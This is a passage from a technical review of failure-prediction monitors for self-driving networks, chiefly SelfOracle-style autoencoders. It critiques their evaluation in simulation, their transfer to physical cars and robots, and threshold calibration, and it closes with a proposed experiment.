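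The lead over SelfOracle is less certain than the totals suggest. The 2025 paper reports a statistically significant lead in most InterFuser settings. In the conference version of the same paper, Naziri and colleagues (2026) add a table of results corrected for multiple comparisons. There, the difference is significant in one of six InterFuser settings and none of the six Transfuser settings, although they still write "most" in the text. They report no test of whether SelfOracle beat random choice.

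With Transfuser, a simpler rule of testing the first four road users to come near the car produced 34 collisions to Foresee's 28, but it needed 384 risky points compared with Foresee's 179. With InterFuser, the same rule found only 30 collisions, slightly fewer than random choice. The best way to choose test moments may therefore depend on the driving system.

### Where SelfOracle's collisions came from

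The InterFuser results vary widely between traffic situations.

| Situation | Random | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone crosses in front of the car | 7.7 | 3.7 | 13.3 |
| An obstacle appears after a turn | 14.3 | 40.0 | 39.0 |
| Another vehicle runs a red light | 4.7 | 18.7 | 21.7 |
| The car turns left across oncoming traffic | 5.7 | 2.3 | 14.3 |
| The car turns right into crossing traffic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.3 |

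SelfOracle did about as well as Foresee in two situations. In the other three combined, it found 6 collisions, while random choice found 14.

SelfOracle's success with vehicles running red lights is unexpected, because such a vehicle looks like any other. SelfOracle may have been detecting unfamiliar places rather than danger. If a junction looked unlike the training images, SelfOracle would have ranked it highly whether or not anyone was about to run the light, and clips from that junction would often have included the offending vehicle. But SelfOracle did no better than chance on the left and right turns, which also happened at junctions, so this can't be the whole explanation. Naziri and colleagues could test it by choosing clips at random from the same places and checking whether those clips produce as many collisions.

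Rear collisions account for half of the failures SelfOracle found with InterFuser. Without them, SelfOracle found 33 failures, random choice 29 and Foresee 82. Nearly all of SelfOracle's rear collisions happened in the situation with an obstacle after a turn. Naziri and colleagues do not explain this cluster, but elsewhere in the paper they blame rear collisions on the test car driving too slowly, which suggests that another vehicle hit it from behind. A front camera can't show that vehicle approaching.

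With Transfuser, SelfOracle found more pedestrian collisions than Foresee (14 against 7), but with InterFuser it found only 2, fewer than the 5 found by random selection. Reversals like this make it hard to tell what the reconstruction loss was responding to.

### Was the comparison fair to the autoencoder?

Stocco and colleagues originally trained SelfOracle on about an hour of images from the centre camera, roughly 275 times as many as the 151 used here. If the 151 images came from one continuous drive, they show a few streets at most. A high loss could then mean only that the car had turned into a street the autoencoder had never seen.

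Naziri and colleagues could have trained SelfOracle on a much longer recording and removed the near misses using the distances to other road users that Foresee already calculates. Near misses are a reasonable concern because they occur in recordings of city traffic, and an autoencoder trained on them may learn to reproduce them. Naziri and colleagues argue that their version of SelfOracle performs competitively, but they report no results for a larger training set, so we don't know how much the small one hurt its performance.

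Averaging between waypoints could also hide a brief danger. If a pedestrian steps out during a five-second stretch of 100 frames and raises the loss from its normal 0.04 to 0.12 for half a second, the average is only 0.048. A stretch with an unusual shopfront and a steady loss of 0.05 would rank higher. SelfOracle's usual average over a few frames would have preserved the peak. Averaging over a whole stretch also hides when the peak occurred, so a clip may be centred on the wrong moment.

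Foresee also had the advantage of using the exact position of every road user in all directions, while SelfOracle had one forward-facing camera. For each driving system, about three quarters of the collisions that Foresee found were side collisions, in which the other vehicle may often have been out of the camera's view.

Naziri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a moment to retest is a different task from predicting a crash. The original drive was safe, so SelfOracle had to find moments that would become dangerous if someone else behaved differently. This is hard even with information about movement. When Naziri and colleagues trained a classifier on the distance, relative speed and time to collision in each encounter, 59% to 88% of the encounters it flagged did not lead to a crash.

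The study therefore gives weak evidence that a poorly trained autoencoder can guide testing better than chance in some traffic situations. It does not show how well a properly trained SelfOracle would perform. Naziri and colleagues also ran Foresee in heavy fog and rain, where reconstruction loss might have been more useful, but they did not run SelfOracle in those conditions.

### What the study can say about warning time

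The study did not measure how long before a crash SelfOracle raises an alarm. SelfOracle scored drives that ended safely, and the collisions happened later, in altered reruns that it did not score. Naziri and colleagues cut the 10-second clips with the risky point in the middle, so the five seconds before that point reflect how the clips were cut, not the time between an alarm and a crash.

They also report that Foresee was 1.42 times as fast as SelfOracle at finding collisions, measured by the area under a curve of collisions against hours of testing. For InterFuser, the ratio of the areas is 1.44, exactly the ratio of the total numbers of collisions, so it gives little information about speed beyond the fact that Foresee found more collisions.

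The discarded routes would have been more useful for measuring warning time. The car crashed on 26 routes without any changes to the traffic, and SelfOracle could have scored the frames before each crash. The altered clips contain many more collisions. Naziri and colleagues count over 600 in the whole study, and rerunning those clips while recording the camera images would show whether the loss rose before impact, by how much and how early. Clips in which the car avoided a collision would provide the false alarm rate.

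### Other tests in traffic

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) compared SelfOracle with a monitor for Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA. The model writes a short reason for its next manoeuvre and then plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Yu and colleagues ran it in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives and selected 100 plans with sound written reasons, nine of which they judged unsafe.

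SelfOracle's simple autoencoder flagged three of the nine unsafe plans and 16 of the 91 safe ones, so about five in six alarms were false. Flagging 19 plans at random would catch at least three unsafe ones nearly a quarter of the time. Of another 15 unsafe plans, from hand-picked hazardous scenes, the simple autoencoder flagged one and the VAE flagged two.

The autoencoder scores only the images, whereas Yu and colleagues checked whether the planned path matched the written reason. Seven of the nine unsafe plans did not match. The team's best monitor flagged most of the mismatched plans but also raised many false alarms.

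In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) do report warning times in CARLA traffic. They monitored Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which has separate modules for detecting obstacles, predicting their movements, planning a path and controlling the car. One of their baselines uses SelfOracle's principle but reconstructs the messages between these modules instead of camera images.

The study's own monitor also reads the messages, but it learns from simulated drives labelled by whether a collision follows. With a false positive rate of 5% per frame, it gave a median warning of 4.2 seconds in one of the two traffic settings and 2.8 seconds in the other. The share of pre-collision frames it recognised was 38 and 30 percentage points higher than the strongest baseline's. Several seconds of warning are therefore possible in simulated traffic, at least for a monitor that tracks other road users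 and has learned from examples of collisions, neither of which SelfOracle does.

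## Whether the results carry over to physical vehicles

No published study seems to have measured how early a reconstruction-loss monitor warns of failures on a physical car, or how often it raises false alarms there. Researchers have studied parts of the question by comparing how driving networks fail in a simulator and on a model car, training a VAE on recordings from a full-size car, and letting small robots act on an autoencoder's alarm.

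For the simulator results to hold on a road, three things would have to carry over:

- the driving network's failures, so that conditions that make the simulated car leave the road do the same to the physical one;
- the ranking of scenes by reconstruction loss, so that dangerous scenes still score higher than safe ones;
- the alarm threshold, so that the same loss still separates them.

The loss can still rank dangerous scenes above ordinary ones on a physical vehicle even if the alarm threshold set in simulation no longer works. Suppose that in a simulator the loss is about 0.04 in ordinary driving and 0.08 before a failure, and the threshold is 0.06. If a real camera adds 0.03 to every loss, dangerous scenes still score higher, at 0.11, but ordinary frames score 0.07 and set off constant false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.09 fixes this. But if ordinary losses on the road range from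 0.04 to 0.12, no threshold will work well.

### A model car and its simulated twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested whether failures carry over from simulation to a physical car. They used a Donkey Car, an open-source 1:16 scale model car, and a simulator with a copy of the car, its camera and its track. The track was an 11-metre loop, 52 centimetres wide, with no other traffic, and the car's top speed was 1.4 metres a second.

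DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch were each trained twice, once on 30 human-driven laps in the simulator and once on 30 with the physical car. No network trained in the simulator drove the physical car. Each of the six networks first drove 50 laps in the environment it was trained for without leaving the track.

The simulator provides the car's distance from the centre of the road, but the physical car had only a camera. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella therefore trained another network to estimate the distance from an image. They used a network called CycleGAN to make 5,362 simulated images with known positions look like photographs of the real track. The restyled images kept their position labels, so nobody had to measure thousands of real positions for training. On 6,638 real photographs taken at known positions, the estimate was wrong by 2.3 centimetres on average, or about 4% of the track's width.

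The table shows how much ordinary driving differed between the simulator and the physical car.

| Driving network | Steering angle | Lateral position | Dropout uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | No significant difference | Small difference | Negligible difference |
| Chauffeur | No significant difference | Large difference | Small difference |
| Epoch | No significant difference | Negligible difference | Large difference |

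The differences in position and uncertainty were statistically significant for all three networks, though some were negligible in size. The physical car followed a less smooth path, with sharper corrections, and its networks' predictions were generally more uncertain. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella suggest noisier images, changing light and the delay before the wheels respond as possible causes.

The match in steering is not very informative. Both versions of each network learned from a person driving round the same track, so they should produce a similar mix of steering angles over a lap. A car can produce the right mix and still turn slightly too late at every bend.

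Uncertainty also poorly reflected how much the driving had changed. Epoch's uncertainty rose the most, although its position hardly changed. Chauffeur's position changed a lot, with only a small rise in uncertainty. A monitor could therefore raise more alarms on a physical car even if the car drives no worse.

### Failures under altered images

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella then altered the camera images while the car was driving. They used 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and low contrast, each at five strengths. They also used adversarial images, with a pattern calculated to push the steering left or right. In total they ran 642 one-lap tests, half in simulation and half with the physical car. The table shows their results summed over the three networks.

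| Change to the image | Tests in each world | Failures in the simulator | Failures on the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| All corruptions | 285 | 197 | 206 |
| Adversarial pattern | 36 | 32 | 22 |

They conclude that corruptions cause more failures on the physical car, but the total number of failures rose only from 197 in simulation to 206 on the physical car, and for Epoch it fell from 77 to 72. The difference in severity is clearer. The simulated car left the track and did not get back on it in 152 laps, compared with 191 for the physical car.

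Adversarial images caused fewer failures on the physical car than in the simulator, and none of the attacks was more severe on the car. The attack adds a fixed pattern to every image, and Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella think the noise and variety of real images make the pattern less effective.

The simulator was still a useful guide to which corruptions were dangerous. Based on the published counts, the simulated and physical cars both succeeded or both failed in about 85% of the corruption tests, compared with 59% if their results had been unrelated. However, in a separate analysis of 86 laps that were safe in the simulator, the physical car failed on 25 of the matching laps.

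Failures in bad weather, the main condition in the SelfOracle study, carried over well by this count. But nearly every lap with weather effects failed both in simulation and with the physical vehicle, so a difference could hardly have shown up. Software also added the effects after the camera had taken the image, so the experiment didn't test the drops on the lens or reflections from the road that real rain can cause.

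### From dropout uncertainty to reconstruction loss

The experiment provides only indirect evidence about reconstruction loss because it did not include an autoencoder. It does give a reason to distrust thresholds set in simulation, since uncertainty was higher on the physical car even in ordinary laps. Unfamiliar images can't explain the increase, because each network had trained on images from the environment it was tested in. Reconstruction loss might well be higher on a physical car too, because camera noise and changing light affect it directly.

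The evidence on ranking is more encouraging. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella took the 86 laps that were safe in the simulator and split them by the driving network's average uncertainty in simulation. Of the 42 laps with high uncertainty, 21 failed on the physical car, compared with four of the 44 with low uncertainty. A score from the simulator could therefore identify conditions that were dangerous for the physical car, even though the values themselves did not match.

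Reconstruction loss may not do this as well, because SelfOracle's alarms in the simulator depended mainly on the weather, whereas dropout uncertainty comes from the driving network. The comparison also used averages over whole laps, so it did not measure warning time.

Feng and colleagues tested the ranking more directly, and their single-frame monitors mostly did no better than guessing on a different collection of videos. But most of those tests used real images for training and simulated images for testing. Only one test per monitor went from simulated to real images, the direction that matters for physical vehicles.

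In that test, reconstruction loss did comparatively well at separating real street images with added rain from the same images without it. A VAE trained on real images had an AUC-ROC of 0.87, and one trained on simulated images had about 0.72. Some of the ranking therefore carried over. However, the rain was synthetic, the 480 test frames came from ten short videos, and the test involved no driving network, so there were no driving failures to predict.

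### Why the threshold needs refitting

A threshold depends on how large the loss usually is in ordinary driving, and a real camera changes that in several ways. The Gamma curve from the SelfOracle study gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Its average loss was 0.038, and 5% of ordinary frames exceeded a threshold of 0.056.

Random camera noise adds its variance to the mean squared error, because an autoencoder can't predict it. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 adds only 0.0004. This would raise the share of ordinary frames above the threshold from 5% to 5.3%.

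A change in exposure can matter much more. Suppose the camera makes the whole image 0.1 brighter as the car leaves a tunnel, and the decoder still produces the usual brightness. If its other errors average to zero, the loss rises by $0.1^2$, or 0.01, and 21% of such frames exceed the threshold. If the image is 0.15 brighter, 67% do.

Real scenes also contain more detail to reconstruct. Feng and colleagues measured an average entropy of 4.66 in training images from simulated videos and 5.36 in those from real ones. Even within the Udacity simulator, the threshold differed between tracks.

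A calibrated test like that of Cai and Koutsoukos has the same problem. If its calibration images are rendered and most real images have larger reconstruction errors, ordinary driving will produce p-values close to zero and set off the alarm constantly. The calibration images have to come from the camera that the monitor will use.

Refitting is fairly easy because it requires a recording of ordinary driving but no recorded failures. It restores the intended share of ordinary frames above the threshold if later driving resembles the recording, but it doesn't restore the monitor's ability to detect danger.

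Suppose ordinary losses on a real road average 0.050 with a standard deviation of 0.020, twice that in the simulator. A refitted Gamma curve would put the 5% threshold at 0.087. A dangerous scene with a loss of 0.075 would then not trigger the alarm on the road, although it would have in the simulator.

### A VAE trained on a full-size car

In *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018) avoided the transfer problem by training on real images. They recorded about four hours of human driving around Boston in a Toyota Prius and used three quarters of it for training. Their VAE encodes each image as 25 numbers, one of which is the steering command. Unlike SelfOracle, their system uses the same network to predict the steering and score the image.

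The score also differs from plain pixel error. The VAE decodes 20 random draws of the code, and the monitor divides each pixel's error by how much that pixel varies among the 20 copies:

$$D(x, \hat{x}) = \text{average over pixels } p \text{ of } \frac{\left|x^{(p)} - \mathbb{E}[\hat{x}^{(p)}]\right|}{\sqrt{\text{Var}[\hat{x}^{(p)}]}}$$

An error of 0.1 at a pixel counts as 10 if the copies typically vary by 0.01 there, but only as 2 if they vary by 0.05. In Amini and colleagues' examples, the copies varied most around nearby vehicles, the distant horizon and snow beside the road. Dividing by the variation should reduce false alarms from details that the VAE always reconstructs badly, but it could also hide a real hazard in those parts of the image.

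Amini and colleagues trained the VAE on daytime driving and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores. The monitor flagged 97% of night-time frames. It also flagged every frame recorded while the camera's white balance was wrong, a fault they describe as common in that sensor.

These are good results for detecting unfamiliar images on a real road, but they do not show whether the monitor can predict failures. A person was driving, so there were no failures from which to measure warning time, and Amini and colleagues do not report whether the network's steering got worse at night. Most cars are also routinely driven at night, so a monitor trained this way would raise an alert on every journey after dark.

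The study gives no false alarm rate for new daytime drives. Its threshold flags an average of 1.5 training frames a second, out of the 30 the camera records. The rate on a whole journey could be higher, because the study used only stretches where the car kept to its lane, without turns or lane changes.

One of their results does connect the VAE to driving errors. The variance of the steering number was about 18 times as high for the images with the worst steering predictions as for those with the best. This variance measures the network's uncertainty about steering rather than its reconstruction loss.

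Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, tried to predict failures from real-car recordings. They trained a driving network on a third of about 150,000 short sequences from a car in Switzerland. On another third, they noted where the network's speed or steering differed too much from the human driver's, and trained a second network to predict whether such a disagreement would occur within the next two seconds.

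They report that the disagreements are predictable, but a disagreement is much less serious than a crash. A network that would have braked slightly later than the human may still have stopped in time. The two-second window includes the present moment, so a correct prediction may come with no warning. Their monitor was also trained on labelled failures, unlike SelfOracle.

### Robots that acted on the alarm

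Among the physical tests covered here, only those on small robots let an alarm change what the vehicle did. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) used an autoencoder to decide when a camera-guided robot should follow its neural network. The robot followed the network in familiar surroundings, where it travelled 50% faster than with a cautious fallback policy, and reverted to that policy in unfamiliar ones. A false alarm therefore slowed the robot, which is much less serious than causing an emergency stop in traffic.

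Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, tested emergency braking on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot used in teaching and research. The monitor scored the latent code of a β-VAE instead of the reconstructed image. They trained the β-VAE on 2,350 real city images, adjusted it with 620 images from the robot's track and used another 620 for calibration. They set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores for ordinary images.

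In each of 40 runs, the robot started 70 centimetres from an obstacle in its lane. Its steering program only followed the lane lines, so the monitor had to stop it. The robot stopped in time in 35 runs and hit the obstacle in five. The median distance left was 14.5 centimetres.

In every run, including the five collisions, the monitor flagged at least one image taken before the vehicle reached the obstacle. It would have scored perfectly if Yuhas and colleagues had tested it only on the recorded images. In the collisions, however, the flag came too late to prevent the crash. The camera took 30 images a second, but the monitor typically needed about half a second to process each one it handled, and between 0.6 and 1.3 seconds just before the collisions.

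A monitor that uses reconstruction loss could be slower still on such a robot, because it also has to run the decoder. Feng and colleagues timed one at 347 milliseconds per image on the same small computer, where the β-VAE took 231. The reconstruction monitor took 13 milliseconds on a workstation. An accelerator chip cut the β-VAE's time on the small computer to 21 milliseconds, but the decoder could not run fully on the chip, and the reconstruction monitor became slower. A full-size car has a much faster computer, but its warning times should still include that computer's delay.

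The success rate of 87.5% is hard to interpret because Yuhas and colleagues report no runs on an empty lane. With the threshold at the 80th percentile, about one ordinary image in five should set off the alarm. The monitor processed an average of seven images per run. A monitor that flagged a fifth of images at random would have stopped the robot within seven images in 79% of runs.

The stopping positions suggest that the monitor was probably reacting to the obstacle. In 25 of the 40 runs, the robot came within 20 centimetres of the obstacle or hit it, and random alarms would usually have stopped it earlier. Nobody can calculate the monitor's false-alarm rate, however. The experiment shows that a VAE monitor can stop a robot before an unfamiliar object. It doesn't show that the monitor can detect when a neural network is about to steer badly, because the collisions weren't failures of a driving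 network.

### Between the simulator and the road

A test can combine a physical car with simulated images. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared four ways of testing a Donkey Car:

| Test | What the car's camera input shows | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Rendered scene | Simulated car |
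| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Rendered scene | Physical car |
| Mixed reality | Real scene with rendered obstacles added | Physical car |
| Physical test | Real scene | Physical car |

Hundreds of matched tests took place in two rooms, one of which had backgrounds and a track layout new to the car. Mixed reality came closest to the physical tests. Differences in what the car's sensors recorded affected its behaviour more than differences in how it moved did.

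Results for a monitor that depends on camera images may not carry over to physical vehicles if the simulator's images look rendered. Simulating the tyres and steering accurately would do little to make the reconstruction losses realistic. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing has the same problem, because the autoencoder would receive only rendered images even though a real car was moving.

Mixed reality keeps the real camera's noise and exposure, so engineers could use it to check a threshold without placing real obstacles in the car's path. But if the added obstacle's edges or lighting look artificial, the reconstruction loss may rise because of the editing rather than the obstacle. An experimenter could test for this by adding a familiar, harmless object in the same way. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not set out to test a failure monitor, so the size of this effect is unknown.

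### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would run the same monitor on a physical car and a simulated copy of it, on the same track and in the same conditions. A model car is a good place to start because it can leave the track hundreds of times without much damage. The motion-capture cameras that Lambertenghi and colleagues installed around their tracks would give the car's true position, with no need to estimate it from images.

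Three versions of the monitor would show which parts carry over:

| Autoencoder trained on | Threshold set on | What a good result on the physical car would show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated images | Simulated driving | The whole monitor carries over |
| Simulated images | Physical driving | The ranking carries over, but the threshold does not |
| Physical images | Physical driving | The method works on a physical car after retraining |

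The experimenters would fix the thresholds, the reaction period and the definition of a failure before the test drives. For example, *Dual Stress* (2026) reports tests of a vehicle navigation monitor under eleven preregistered conditions, including sensor delays of 50 and 100 milliseconds, with all thresholds unchanged.

The changes should be made in front of the lens, using lamps, dimmed lights, artificial fog or water, and the simulator should reproduce them as closely as possible. Some should start suddenly and others build up slowly, since *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for monitors that can detect both. They should also be mild enough that the car still completes many laps without failing, so that the experiment can show whether the monitor predicts failures or only detects the changes.

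About 140 failures in simulation and 140 on a physical track would be enough to measure the difference in true positive rate to within roughly 10 percentage points, if the rate is close to SelfOracle's 77%. This is feasible with a model car. In *Mind the Gap!*, 72% of the physical laps with corrupted images failed and a test took about five minutes, so collecting 140 physical failures would take around 16 hours. The track should be longer than an 11-metre loop, though, because on a loop that short a warning three seconds ahead comes more than a third of a lap before the failure, when the camera may be facing another bend.

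Measuring false alarms takes longer. If the monitor raises no false alarms in 30 hours of uneventful driving, the experimenters can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one per ten hours. The 50 ordinary laps that each network drove in *Mind the Gap!* would take less than seven minutes at top speed. The 30 hours should cover different days and times of day, because a patch of sunlight that sets off the alarm every afternoon would not appear in a morning recording.

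For each failure, the experimenters should record when the alarm started and whether it came early enough to help. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for simulated robots, proposes counting an alarm as useful only while an effective response is still possible. It also uses the false alarm rate measured on separate runs instead of the rate the threshold was meant to produce.

How early a warning must come depends on whether an automatic brake or a human driver responds to it. A car at 30 miles an hour that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 13 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in about one second. An automatic brake could therefore use a warning of little more than a second, plus the monitor's processing time, while a human driver would need several seconds.

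The main drives should leave the alarm disconnected from the brakes, so that failures happen as they would without it. Further drives could then connect the two. *Dual Stress* reports that acting on the alarm prevented 82 of 85 collisions, but it does not compare this with identical braking at times when no alarm had sounded. A physical test should include that comparison from the start.

The same experiment with a full-size car would need a closed track and a safety driver, who would usually take over before the car left the road. An intervention doesn't prove that the car would have failed, since a nervous driver may take over when the network was about to correct itself. The experimenters could exclude interventions made before a wheel crossed a lane marking, or replay the moments before each intervention in the simulator to see where the car would have gone. The safety driver should not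 hear the alarm, because taking over in response to a false alarm would make it look like a correct prediction.
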